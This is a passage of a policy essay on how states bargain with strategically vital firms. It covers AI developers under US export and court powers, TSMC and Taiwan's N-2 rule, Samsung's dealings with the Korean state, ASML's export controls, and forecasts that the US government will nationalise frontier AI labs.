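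OpenAI wrote to Newsom five days later. It supported auditors inside companies and controls for shutting models down, but not court orders to block them.

A firm might want this kind of law for selfish reasons as well as for safety. A court would have to hear the firm's evidence before stopping a model, which no official had to do in June. The law would also bind competitors, so a cautious firm would lose less business to a reckless one. The firm would be accepting a power that the government can use against every developer in exchange for limits on a power that it has already used against one. That trade works only if the new law also restricts the old export powers. Otherwise, Commerce could still send is-informed letters about models, and developers would have two authorities to worry about.

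In September, David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were free to slow down by themselves (Constantin, 2026, *Trump’s former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He accused AI companies of wanting antitrust law suspended so they could "form a cartel", and of seeking an approval process that would replace product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm their products cause. He had earlier accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators.

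His worry about liability is reasonable. A developer whose model had passed a government review could tell an injured customer that officials had judged it safe, and Congress might even bar such lawsuits. Large companies can also afford compliance more easily. An audit that costs $20 million a year would take 0.04% of revenue for a developer with $50 billion in sales, but 10% for one with $200 million.

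The suspicion fits Anthropic's California proposal less well. A court order would apply only to a model that posed a serious risk, and the companies most likely to build one are the leading developers, including Anthropic. A company that slowed down alone, as Sacks suggests, would also lose customers to those that kept going. Critics could test the companies' motives by asking whether they would accept a law that left product liability intact, exempted small developers and granted no antitrust waivers.

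## TSMC and Taiwan: a firm that other states also need

The June 2026 export order cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models, and their governments could do little about it. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes almost every leading AI chip, mostly in Taiwan. Its most important foreign customers are American, and their government has more leverage, because it can subsidise TSMC's factories, tax its products or help defend Taiwan. TSMC and Taiwan's government therefore have to bargain with the US government as well as with each other.

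### How TSMC became hard to replace

Taiwan's government set up TSMC in 1987 to move the island into more advanced industry. It recruited Morris Chang, a former senior executive at the American chipmaker Texas Instruments, and provided nearly half of the starting capital. The Dutch electronics company Philips put in more than a quarter and supplied technology. Officials pressed reluctant Taiwanese businesses to invest much of the rest.

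Most chip companies at the time designed and manufactured their own products. TSMC was a foundry, a company that only manufactures chips, so customers could hand over their designs without helping a competitor. As factories became more expensive, more designers gave up their own and sent their orders to TSMC, which used the income to build better ones. TSMC has spent nearly $240 billion on capacity in ten years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*.

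A customer cannot switch foundries quickly, because engineers design each chip for one foundry's process and would have to redo much of the work. Rivals cannot catch up quickly either. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that developing a new process, building the factories and reaching high-volume production takes five to seven years.

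The best-known estimate of Taiwan's share, from a 2021 report by the Boston Consulting Group and the US Semiconductor Industry Association, is 92% of world capacity for the most advanced chips. It describes 2019, and the share has probably fallen since then as companies opened advanced plants elsewhere. TSMC still had about 70% of the whole foundry market by revenue in 2025. Chips of the 7-nanometre generation or newer brought in 79% of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Yicai's *台积电季度净利润创新高* (2026). (A smaller number means a newer process, though it no longer measures any part of the chip.)

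### What Taiwan's government provides and controls

TSMC needs a lot of land, water and electricity, which are all scarce in Taiwan. The government is securing land for TSMC's new plants and supporting their water and power supply, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026). During a severe drought in 2021, officials stopped irrigating large areas of farmland while the chip factories kept running. S&P Global, a research company, estimated that TSMC used about 8% of Taiwan's electricity in 2023 and could use almost 24% by 2030. Since 2023, Taiwan has also let large chip companies subtract 25% of certain research spending and 5% of spending on advanced equipment from their tax bills, up to half of the tax due.

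The state has not kept every input cheap for TSMC. In October 2024 the firm's finance chief said that its electricity price in Taiwan had doubled in a few years and would soon be higher than anywhere else it operated. The increase resembles Vernon's obsolescing bargain, but it may also reflect the state power company's losses on fuel.

Taiwan's government still owns about 6% of TSMC through its National Development Fund and has a representative on the board. The stake gives it information and a voice, but other shareholders could easily outvote it. The government's power to approve TSMC's investments abroad matters more. In July 2026 the economics ministry approved a $20 billion transfer to TSMC's Arizona subsidiary (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC wins approval for US$20 billion investment in Arizona unit*, 2026). That brought the total approved since December 2020 to $44 billion, or about a sixth of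 the $265 billion TSMC plans to invest in Arizona (Focus Taiwan, *Economics Ministry approves US$44B in TSMC U.S. investments since 2020*). TSMC will probably need approval many more times, though the subsidiary can pay for some of the work from its own sales, loans and US subsidies.

Taiwan's government would find it difficult to refuse approval once TSMC had made a public promise to an American president. In March 2025, TSMC announced an extra $100 billion investment in Arizona. Premier Cho Jung-tai said that the government had discussed the project with TSMC but first learned from the official announcement that the deal was final (Taipei Times, 2025). The cabinet promised a legal review while endorsing the company's expansion.

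### Keeping the newest processes at home

Taiwan also limits which technology TSMC can use abroad. In late 2024, then economics minister J.W. Kuo said TSMC could not yet make 2-nanometre chips overseas (Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese law prevents TSMC from producing 2nm chips overseas*). In 2025 Cho confirmed an "N-1" policy, under which overseas plants must stay at least one generation behind the newest process in Taiwan. According to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan's government strengthens 'silicon shield'*, the policy's legal basis is Article 22 of the amended Industrial Innovation Act. By the end of the year officials were describing a stricter "N-2" rule, which requires a two-generation gap.

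N-2 is the latest version of the rule for which officials have given a number of generations. In its July 2026 statement, the cabinet repeated the aim of keeping the most advanced technology in Taiwan but didn't give a number.

The effect of N-2 depends on what counts as a generation. TSMC's first Arizona plant complies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan considers TSMC export ban*. The second will make 3-nanometre chips from 2027, when the 2-nanometre process will be only one generation ahead, not the two that N-2 requires. The second plant would comply if officials counted A16, an improved version of the 2-nanometre process, as a separate generation.

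TSMC's latest plans for Arizona include 2-nanometre plants. If A16 counts as a separate generation, these plants could comply with Taiwan's rule that overseas plants stay two generations behind from 2028, when TSMC expects to start volume production of the next process, A14. Otherwise, they would have to wait for A14's successor. Taiwan's government can therefore make large concessions to Washington without formally abandoning the rule.

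TSMC might lose business if the N-2 rule is interpreted strictly. TrendForce's *Samsung Set to Benefit from TSMC's 'N-2' Rule* (2025) cites South Korean reports that AMD and Google were considering Samsung's factory in Texas for 2-nanometre chips. If American customers moved there, Taiwan would keep its technology at home, but the world would depend less on Taiwan.

### How a third party changes the bargain

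In the earlier Nash example, a firm and its home state divided 100, with outside options of 30 and 20. A foreign government can change the division without joining the negotiation. It can subsidise a plant abroad, which improves the firm's outside option, or tax the firm's exports, which reduces the value of cooperation at home.

| What the foreign government does | Value of cooperating at home | Firm's outside option | Firm gets | Home state gets |
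|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 30 | 55 | 45 |
| Subsidises a plant abroad | 100 | 50 | 65 | 35 |
| Taxes the firm's exports | 80 | 30 | 45 | 35 |
| Does both | 80 | 50 | 55 | 25 |

When the foreign government does both, the firm gets 55, as it did at the start, and its home state bears the entire loss. The foreign government may also have something to offer the home state. Taiwan gets most of its imported weapons from the United States and hopes for American help in a war, so it might accept a loss of 20 on chips to protect that relationship.

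TSMC could not leave Taiwan as easily as the example suggests. Most of its plants, researchers and suppliers are there, so foreign subsidies give it a better alternative for its next factory but not for the whole company. Several governments are competing for new factories. Japan has promised up to ¥1.2 trillion for two plants in Kumamoto, and Germany has promised €5 billion for one in Dresden.

### American subsidies and tariffs

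TSMC has raised its planned investment in Arizona to 22 times the original figure in six years.

| Date | Total planned | What the US government was doing |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | $12 billion | Tightening export rules that stopped TSMC from supplying Huawei |
| December 2022 | $40 billion | Preparing to award subsidies under the new CHIPS Act |
| April 2024 | $65 billion | Offering TSMC $6.6 billion in grants and up to $5 billion in loans |
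| March 2025 | $165 billion | Threatening tariffs on chips |
| July 2026 | $265 billion | Carrying out a trade deal with Taiwan |

The grants came to only about a tenth of the $65 billion plan. A tax credit for chip factories, which Congress raised from 25% to 35% in 2025, could be worth much more, saving TSMC $35 billion on $100 billion of eligible spending. The 2025 law required companies to start construction by the end of 2026 to qualify, which gave TSMC a reason to hurry. In late November, PBS News' *Trump heads to Arizona next week for a high-stakes expansion* (2026) reported that President Trump would speak at the groundbreaking for a new TSMC plant on 4 December.

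Under the trade agreement of 15 January 2026, Taiwanese companies are to invest at least $250 billion in American production of chips, energy and AI (Thompson Hine's *U.S. and Taiwan sign agreement on trade investment* (2026)). In a July announcement published by NIST, its standards agency, the US Commerce Department cites a further $250 billion of Taiwanese investment to move other parts of the supply chain to the United States. In return, the United States agreed to cap tariffs on Taiwanese goods at 15%, down from 20%, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

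The deal also ties tariff relief on chips to the construction of American plants. According to Supply Chain Dive's *US, Taiwan ink tariff deal*, a Taiwanese company building a plant in the United States can import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity free of the chip tariff, and 1.5 times its capacity once the plant is finished. If the plant will make one million wafers a year, the company can import 2.5 million during construction and 1.5 million afterwards, when the plant supplies the other million. The tariff-free supply available to American customers stays at 2.5 million, but more of it is made in the United States once the plant is finished.

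The chip tariff has been mild. In January the United States put a 25% duty on a narrow range of advanced chips but exempted those for American data centres. The duty barely affected the $143.2 billion of computer processing units imported in the first half of 2026, according to Hsiao (2026) in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*. A 25% duty on all of them would have cost almost $36 billion, much of it paid by American cloud companies and AI developers. Washington can threaten TSMC with tariffs, but imposing them in full would damage its own AI industry.

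The US government can still threaten to tariff the exempted chips because it has left the exemption under review. Officials were due to report by 1 July but had published nothing by late August (Stan 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*). Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has said he wants a broad chip tariff with exemptions for companies that commit to American manufacturing (Law360, *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*).

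Taiwan's tariff relief proved less secure than its promises to invest. After the general tariffs lost their legal basis, the United States used a different law to put a 10% tariff on Taiwanese goods from 24 July, according to TechNews 科技新報's *美 301 關稅 24 日上路* (2026). That was below the 15% cap Taiwan had promised large investments to obtain. US trade officials later proposed a rate of up to 15% that exempts chips and servers, but kept an alternative of up to 25%. A hearing is due in January 2027 (三立新聞網's *美301調查豁免清單 台股14廠快筆記*).

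### Who gained leverage

American officials credit their trade deal for the latest $100 billion, but Wei stressed demand from American customers. Both probably mattered. The AI boom gave TSMC a reason to build more factories, and US pressure made the company more likely to build them in Arizona.

TSMC kept control over the timing. When an analyst asked about the schedule for the $265 billion, Wei said it would depend on the market. The company plans to spend $60–64 billion worldwide in 2026. If TSMC spent a third of that in Arizona every year, the full plan would take about 13 years, well beyond Trump's term. But the early stages are moving fast. The first plant has been in volume production since the end of 2024, and TSMC has moved up the start of production at the second to the third quarter of 2027, according to Wallstreetcn's *台积电法说会* (2026).

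Expanding abroad has cost TSMC little so far. It expects overseas plants to reduce its gross margin by 2–3 percentage points at first and 3–4 later. Three points of its third-quarter revenue of $46.7 billion would be about $1.4 billion, but its gross margin that quarter was still 66.4%. On the October earnings call, Wei said that TSMC was assessing sites in Texas and discussing cooperation with Terafab, the chip factory project of Elon Musk's companies, but insisted that TSMC would have to operate any shared plant. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, reports that supply-chain sources heard TSMC asserting its bargaining power more openly on that call.

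The United States has gained leverage over TSMC too, because American officials can tax or regulate each finished Arizona plant. They could already restrict which customers TSMC supplied. In 2020 TSMC stopped supplying Huawei, which had provided about 14% of its revenue the year before, because US export rules applied to the chips its factories made with American equipment. In June 2026 two senators asked the administration to stop foundries from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries, according to the Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026).

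Taiwan's government seems to have lost the most. TSMC gained subsidies and better access to its largest market, and the United States gained factories. Taiwan got tariff relief that Washington could revise, while its most important company gained more alternatives to investing at home.

### Does TSMC protect Taiwan?

Many Taiwanese worry about the factories in Arizona because they see TSMC as a "silicon shield" against a Chinese attack. The journalist Craig Addison popularised the term in a 2001 book. On this view, China would hesitate to attack because it needs Taiwan's chips, and the United States would help Taiwan for the same reason.

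Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan could cost the world about $10 trillion, or 10% of global output, in large part because of lost chip production. That estimate does not prove that chips have kept the peace. China also refrained from invading in the four decades before TSMC existed. In 1996, when TSMC was still a modest company, President Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area in response to Chinese missile tests. The United States therefore had other reasons to protect Taiwan, and it is hard to tell how much chips have added to them.

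American export controls have made the shield less of a deterrent to China. Since 2022 they have stopped China from buying the most advanced AI chips, so it would lose less if TSMC's factories closed. It would still lose many other chips and much of its foreign trade.

Some critics fear that TSMC makes an attack more likely because China might want to capture it. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, answered in 2022 that an invasion would leave the factories unable to operate. They rely on constant supplies of foreign equipment, parts, chemicals and software. A more worrying possibility is that China would attack to deprive the United States of chips, even if it did not expect to use the factories itself. That motive would be stronger if Chinese leaders thought Taiwanese chips were about to give the United States a decisive lead in AI.

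In a 2021 article, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy its own chip factories if China invaded. The threat might deter a government that wanted to capture the factories, but not one that wanted them shut down.

The American side of the shield has a different weakness, because a country that depends on a foreign supplier has reason to build an alternative. In September 2025 Lutnick proposed that the United States and Taiwan each make half of the chips America needs. He argued that Washington could hardly protect Taiwan if the United States had to get its chips from the island. Taiwan rejected the proposal.

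Trump has since said that the United States could have half of the chip market by the time he leaves office. Taiwan's economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, replied that America would never have as many TSMC plants as Taiwan, according to *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity* (Tseng, Lin and Chao, 2026). TSMC has 19 advanced manufacturing and packaging plants in Taiwan, and plans 13 more there and 12 in the United States. If it builds them all, about 27% of these 44 plants would be in the United States, though plants vary greatly in size.

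But the United States might not need half of production to feel safe. If the Arizona plants could supply its armed forces and main AI developers, Washington would have less reason to risk a war over chips. Those plants would still depend on processes developed in Taiwan, and the island's science minister, Wu Cheng-wen, insists that TSMC's research will stay there (三立新聞網's *傳台積電擬赴德州設第2園區*). If a war cut off that research, the Arizona plants could keep producing but would gradually fall behind. The shield is therefore likely to weaken over a decade or more, but it could matter less to American leaders well before then.

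TSMC and Taiwan have different interests in where the company builds its plants. A plant in Arizona insures TSMC's shareholders against war, but if it makes other states less willing to protect Taiwan, everyone in Taiwan is less safe. This gives the government a reason to restrict foreign plants even when they are profitable for TSMC.

### Chip factories and model weights

A foreign government that badly needs an AI firm's models could also offer it subsidies or threaten to close a market. But Taiwan relies on the United States, the government pressing TSMC, for military protection, while the United States does not rely on the protection of any government that might try to attract OpenAI or Anthropic. An AI developer based in a smaller country would be a closer parallel.

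TSMC is also much harder to replace than today's AI firms. The Pentagon moved most of its AI work off Anthropic's models within months, while a new chip process takes at least five years to develop. An AI developer would need to be years ahead of its competitors to have similar leverage.

A spy who stole every document about TSMC's newest process would still need the machines, suppliers and experienced engineers to use it, but one who stole an AI model's weights would need only computing power. A rival state therefore has more to gain from stealing from an AI firm than from invading its home country, and foreign dependence on the firm would do little to deter the theft. A rule like N-2 would also be harder to enforce for weights, because officials can see a factory being built in Arizona but may never notice that a file has been copied.

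Taiwan's approach suggests a way to restrict AI exports without cutting off customers. Taiwan lets TSMC sell its newest chips abroad but keeps the process for making them at home. A similar AI policy would let foreigners use the newest model over the internet while its weights stayed on guarded American computers. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models was closer to a ban on selling the chips.

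## What Samsung and ASML have obtained from their home governments

Taiwan's government lost some of its bargaining power over TSMC partly because a more powerful state wanted the company's factories. Samsung Electronics and the Dutch chip-machine maker ASML also dominate smaller economies, so their history helps test whether a company's economic importance leads to favourable treatment at home. Both have obtained a great deal from their governments, but Samsung's leader also went to prison and ASML lost part of its Chinese market.

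### Samsung's share of the South Korean economy

Samsung accounts for 22.8% of South Korea's exports and 26% of the value of its stock market, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Prime Minister Kim* (May 2026). It exported $200.9 billion of goods in the year to June 2026, almost three times as much as its rival SK hynix, according to The Korea Herald's *Samsung Electronics wins record $200b export award amid AI memory boom* (2026). Both companies make memory chips for AI servers, and the country's dependence on that product has grown quickly. Chips made up 51.8% of exports in November, according to Lee's *KOSPI extends 4-day winning streak as strong chip exports lift investor sentiment* (2026).

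Samsung's stock has fallen by roughly 45% since late June, but the main stock index fell by 42%, so Samsung's share of total market value has probably changed little. SK hynix briefly overtook Samsung in June, the first time in 25 years that another company had led the index (Jun, 2026, *SK hynix overtakes Samsung in market value amid AI-driven chip boom*).

The president's office has pointed out that Samsung's sales equal 12.5% of GDP and that 4.6 million South Koreans own its shares (Financial News (2026)). The sales figure overstates Samsung's weight in the economy, because it includes imported parts and phones assembled abroad. The number of shareholders may matter more to politicians, because about one South Korean in eleven loses money when Samsung's share price falls.

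### How the state lost control of Samsung's credit

The South Korean state once had much more bargaining power than the country's businesses. General Park Chung-hee took power in a coup in 1961, arrested leading businessmen for profiteering and released them after they promised to build the industries he wanted. His government also took control of the commercial banks. Companies that met its export targets got cheap loans, often at interest rates below inflation, while those that fell out of favour could lose their credit.

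Samsung's founder, Lee Byung-chul, learned how vulnerable he was to the government in 1966, when officials caught a Samsung fertiliser company smuggling an ingredient for artificial sweetener. He gave the state a 51% stake in the company just as it was finishing a huge new plant. In 1985, under President Chun Doo-hwan, banks cut off credit to Kukje, one of the country's largest business groups, and it collapsed within weeks. Many Koreans believed Kukje was being punished because its chairman had donated too little to Chun's causes.

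This control weakened as the groups found other sources of money. The government privatised the banks in the early 1980s, and large groups increasingly borrowed from insurers and finance companies, some of which they owned. In the 1990s they also borrowed heavily abroad. After the financial crisis of 1997, Samsung Electronics cut its debts and began paying for most of its factories out of profits, so a government threat to withhold bank loans would have had little effect on it.

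Samsung still needed other things from the state, as the bribery case against Lee Byung-chul's grandson showed.

### Lee Jae-yong's conviction and pardon

In 2015 Lee Jae-yong needed shareholders to approve a merger of two Samsung companies that would strengthen his control of the group. The state pension fund, a large shareholder, voted in favour. A court later convicted a former health minister of pressing the fund, while in office, to support the merger. Samsung also paid millions of dollars to benefit a confidante of President Park Geun-hye.

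The payments came to light in 2016. Huge weekly protests followed, parliament impeached the president, and in August 2017 a court sentenced Lee to five years in prison for bribery. An appeals court suspended his sentence in February 2018 and released him. The Supreme Court ordered a retrial, and in January 2021 judges sent him back to prison with a sentence of two and a half years.

He left on parole that August after serving about 60% of the sentence. The justice minister cited the pandemic's effect on the economy. President Moon Jae-in's office called the release a decision in the national interest and mentioned hopes that Lee would help with semiconductors and vaccines. Eleven days later, Samsung said it would invest 240 trillion won (about $205 billion) over three years. It would probably have made much of that investment anyway, since chip demand was booming.

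Lee's sentence ended in July 2022, but the law restricted him from holding a formal post at Samsung for five years. President Yoon Suk-yeol pardoned him in August. The government said it wanted business leaders to help overcome an economic crisis by investing and creating jobs. Lee became executive chairman in October.

The economic case for releasing Lee Jae-yong was weak, because Samsung Electronics made a record profit in 2017 even though he was in jail for most of that year. Officials may have sincerely believed that the company needed him to make large, long-term decisions, and polls suggested that most South Koreans favoured his release.

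Samsung's size may not explain the pardon either. Yoon pardoned Shin Dong-bin, the chairman of the much smaller Lotte group, on the same day, and earlier presidents had pardoned the heads of SK and Hyundai. Lee's father, Lee Kun-hee, received pardons in 1997 and 2009. South Korean presidents have generally been lenient toward the leaders of big business groups, so Lee might have been pardoned even if Samsung had been half as large.

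In a separate case, prosecutors charged Lee in 2020 with stock manipulation and accounting fraud over the 2015 merger and asked for five years in prison. A trial court acquitted him in February 2024, an appeals court agreed a year later, and the Supreme Court confirmed the acquittal in July 2025. The acquittal does not show that Samsung received a favour, because the judges found the evidence insufficient and excluded some of it that investigators had seized improperly.

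The prosecutions are evidence that Samsung's power had limits. Lee spent a total of about a year and a half in prison, even though officials knew how much the economy depended on his company. The public protests had made it hard for politicians to protect him, and judges did not answer to the ministers who worried about exports. Presidents granted Samsung leniency later, once public anger had cooled. The bribes also suggest that Samsung's economic weight was not enough to get Lee what he wanted, since a company that could count on the state's help would have had less reason to pay for it.

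### Tax credits and the 52-hour week

Samsung has benefited from the global competition for chip factories. South Korea raised the tax credit for large companies that invest in chip plants from 8% to 15% in March 2023, and to 20% in February 2025. On 10 trillion won of eligible equipment, the credit is now worth 2 trillion won, up from 800 billion at 8%. The government also chose a site in Yongin, south of Seoul, where Samsung plans to spend 300 trillion won over two decades, and promised to help supply the site with water and electricity.

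SK hynix and smaller companies can claim the same credits as Samsung. Governments in the United States, Japan and Europe were also subsidising chip plants, so the South Korean government had reason to act even without pressure from Samsung.

South Korea's chip industry failed to get an exemption from the country's 52-hour limit on the working week. Samsung and its allies argued that chip researchers needed to work longer before a product launch. Unions opposed the change, and parliament left it out of the special chip industry law it passed in January 2026. An exemption from working-time limits faces organised opponents who know what they would lose, whereas taxpayers barely notice a larger tax credit.

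### The threatened strike of 2026

Samsung's profits from AI chips then led to a dispute with its workers. Membership of its largest union rose from about 6,300 in September 2025 to more than 76,000 in April 2026, according to JURIST's *Samsung Electronics reaches last-minute wage deal with labor union* (2026). The union wanted bonuses equal to 15% of the chip division's operating profit and planned an 18-day strike from 21 May.

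On 17 May Prime Minister Kim Min-seok warned that a strike could cost 1 trillion won a day and as much as 100 trillion won in total. At the daily rate, an 18-day strike would cost 18 trillion won, so the larger figure depends on Samsung having to discard its unfinished chips. Kim threatened to use an emergency power that lets the labour ministry suspend, for up to 30 days, a strike that is likely to seriously harm the economy (The Korea Times, *PM welcomes Samsung Electronics pay talks, warns of possible emergency arbitration*, 2026). A national union federation objected that this would set a precedent for denying workers at any very large company the right to strike.

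Officials disagreed about how forcefully to intervene. The industry minister said emergency intervention would be unavoidable if a strike began, while the labour minister, Kim Young-hoon, was more cautious, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Junggwan*. President Lee Jae-myung wrote that the rights of workers and management deserved equal respect (Quartz (2026)). The prime minister also pressed Samsung to offer a solution and reminded it that generous tax incentives had helped it grow. Past subsidies therefore gave the government grounds to make demands of the company.

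Kim Young-hoon joined the talks himself on 20 May, and the two sides reached a deal hours before the deadline. Financial News reported that The Wall Street Journal had cited government pressure as one of the reasons. Some employees stood to receive bonuses of about US$400,000 from Samsung, and unions in other industries began to make similar demands, according to The Straits Times' *Samsung’s $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea* (2026), whose headline uses Singapore dollars. The government seems to have cared more about keeping the factories running than about which side paid.

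The government later moved closer to management's position. In September the labour ministry issued guidelines saying that employers do not have to bargain over a fixed share of profits. Kim, a former labour activist, said the planned Samsung strike would have been illegal under them. He worried that profit-sharing demands would put off foreign investors (Lim, 2026, *Samsung's profit-sharing strike could have been illegal under new guidance*). His concern about investors is a good example of structural power, because he was a minister with strong political reasons to side with the union.

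### ASML's warnings and Project Beethoven

ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the smallest features on advanced chips. It made up about 20% of the main Dutch share index in early 2024, and about 40% of its staff in the Netherlands were foreign, according to SemiWiki's *Chip titan ASML suffers new strain of ‘Dutch disease’*. Dutch politics was becoming less welcoming to foreign workers. Parliament had cut a tax break for skilled migrants and wanted fewer foreign students, and Geert Wilders's anti-immigration party had won the November 2023 election.

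In January 2024 ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, said the company would grow elsewhere if it could not bring in the people it needed. Crowded roads, a housing shortage, slow building permits and a full electricity grid also hindered its expansion around Eindhoven. By March the Dutch government had set up a task force, codenamed Beethoven, to keep ASML from expanding abroad, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times.

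The Dutch government announced the resulting €2.51 billion programme on 28 March. The Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands to invest €2.5 billion to strengthen business climate* (2024) describes spending on education, research and infrastructure in the region, with both central and local authorities taking part. The government also promised to ease taxes on business. It later restored most of the migrants' tax break and dropped a planned tax on share buybacks, which helped many companies besides ASML.

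Dutch ministers had recent reasons to take ASML's warning seriously. In 2018 they had dropped a plan to abolish the dividend tax, a change that Unilever and Shell both wanted. Unilever chose London as its single headquarters in 2020, and Shell moved there in 2022. These events also show that size alone had not got either company the tax policy it wanted.

It is uncertain how much of the €2.5 billion resulted from ASML's warnings. The Government of the Netherlands (2023) had described support for the chip industry in a letter to parliament the previous December, before Wennink's warning. Eindhoven's residents also needed the houses and railways. De With points out in *Beethoven and the cheese slicer* (2024) that the programme could not make up for money the industry lost when the government froze the National Growth Fund. The warnings probably affected the speed and size of the programme more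 than its aims.

ASML promised little in return. It welcomed the plan but said it was still deciding where to grow, according to The Star's *Dutch will spend $2.7 billion on improving infrastructure to keep ASML* (2024). In April it signed a letter of intent with Eindhoven for a new site with room for 20,000 employees.

### Export restrictions on ASML

While it was trying to keep ASML, the Dutch government was also limiting what the company could sell to China.

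| Date | What the Dutch government did |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Withheld the licence ASML needed to ship an EUV machine to China |
| September 2023 | Required licences for ASML's more advanced immersion machines, its next most capable type |
| January 2024 | Revoked a licence, which stopped shipments of some of those machines |
| March 2024 | Announced the €2.51 billion programme |
| September 2024 | Extended the licence requirement to two older immersion models |

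The United States had pressed for these limits and could also act without Dutch consent, because ASML's machines contain American parts and a subsidiary in San Diego makes their light sources. In October 2023 the United States had put its own controls on the two older models. The Dutch decision of September 2024, which ASML called a technical change, therefore mainly returned the licensing to the Dutch government.

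Chinese companies bought 46% of the lithography systems that ASML sold in the third quarter of 2023, according to Data Center Dynamics, though some were probably stocking up before the rules tightened. China still provided more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024, because the restrictions let Chinese factories keep buying older machines.

A bill in the US Congress, the MATCH Act, now puts that business at risk. It would cover immersion machines generally and the servicing of equipment already in China, and would give allies 150 days to adopt matching controls (EconoTimes, *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access*, 2026). The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the bill went "far, far too far" and could stop ASML from doing business in China at all (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026).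 Dutch ministers had already been to Washington twice by June to discuss it (NL Times, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*, 2026).

ASML's importance has therefore brought it diplomatic help, which may yet soften the bill. But the Dutch government is defending the existing controls as its own sovereign choice and is not offering to lift them.

### Why money comes more easily than freedom from security policy

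Samsung and ASML have obtained money and infrastructure, and in Samsung's case leniency for its leader, more easily than freedom from security policy. One reason is that restricting exports costs the home state much less than it costs the firm. If a new control removed €3 billion of ASML's annual sales in China, and a third of that would have been profit, ASML would lose €1 billion a year before tax. At the standard Dutch corporate tax rate of 25.8%, the treasury would lose at most about €260 million in revenue, and less if ASML sold some of the machines to other customers. If ASML built its next campus in another country, the Netherlands would also lose jobs, suppliers and research.

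Another country can also punish a state for giving way to a company on security policy. The Netherlands relies on American protection through NATO, which no company can replace. Overspending on roads around Eindhoven will draw complaints from other Dutch regions, but it does not put the alliance at risk.

Firms and officials also disagree less about subsidies than about sales to China. Samsung, ASML and their governments all wanted the companies to expand at home, and they argued mostly about how much the governments would pay. In the dispute over China, ASML wanted to make the sales that officials had decided to prevent.

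South Korea is a weaker test of this distinction because the most damaging limits on Samsung's business in China have come from the United States. In 2025 the United States replaced its open-ended permission to send American equipment to Samsung's Chinese factories with annual approvals. The South Korean government had argued for its companies but could not restore the old terms. It also cannot protect Samsung from American trade policy. In December 2026 President Trump renewed a threat of tariffs of up to 300% on companies that do not build factories in the United States (Jie, 2026, *Trump’s 300% tariff threat piles pressure on Samsung, SK hynix*).

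### What two cases can support

The evidence for the security side of the distinction comes mostly from one company, ASML, whose government was under pressure from a much stronger ally. A state that set its security policy alone might be more willing to make exceptions for its largest firm. We also can't tell from two successes how often a dominant company asks for money and gets nothing, though the cases of Unilever and Shell suggest that this happens.

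The cases also do not separate the effect of economic weight from that of the advantages that usually accompany it. Samsung's founding family has decades of political connections, and ASML has a technology that nobody else can supply, so either firm might have done well with a smaller share of the national economy.

The leading American AI developers differ from Samsung and ASML in ways that mostly weaken their bargaining position. No single developer matters as much to the US economy as Samsung does to South Korea's. The United States also sets its own security policy and presses other countries to follow it, so a developer can't ask its government to resist foreign pressure, as ASML can. And export controls cover only some of ASML's machines and customers, whereas US officials have treated Anthropic's main product as a security matter both when the military uses it and when foreigners do.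 If economic weight helps least in security policy, AI developers are at a disadvantage because more of their business is exposed to it than either chip company's.

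## What changes if one firm's AI becomes decisive for national power

A frontier AI firm might eventually make a product that could decide a war, such as a model that could break into an enemy's networks at will or do the research of thousands of scientists. Neither Samsung nor ASML makes such a product. If an AI firm did, its government would have far more to gain from controlling it, and the firm's leaders might have less reason to obey the government. Anthropic's Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities, gave an early, partial indication in 2026 of how both sides might behave.

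### Predictions of a state takeover

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction of a government takeover in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he forecast that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. He expected officials to do little until something frightened them, such as discovering Chinese spies in leading laboratories. They would then move very fast, as they did in March 2020, when Congress responded to the pandemic by spending more than 10% of GDP. He expected a few hundred core researchers to move to a secure site and Congress to find trillions of dollars for chips and electricity.

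His main argument was that a start-up cannot stop a determined foreign intelligence service from copying its model weights, so it would soon lose any lead without the state's protection. He also thought that no government would leave its most powerful weapon under a chief executive's command, and that firms racing each other would not slow down when safety required it.

Aschenbrenner thought AI firms might work for the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or merge more or less voluntarily into a joint venture with the cloud companies. He did not expect the military to employ every researcher. In 2024, Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis used the term "soft nationalization" for a gradual version of these arrangements, in which the government adds one form of control after another without buying the firm. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025)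 repeats the argument about spies and notes that a congressional commission on China had formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) explains how to reduce the dangers if the US government does take direct control.

The prediction is hard to prove wrong because it covers so many arrangements. By December 2026, American officials were testing new models before release, and six companies had signed a voluntary accord on safety. But the leading developers still competed with each other, owned their models and chose most of their customers. That is some way short of even the joint venture, though Aschenbrenner's deadline is one or two years away.

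### Predictions that a firm or faction takes over the state

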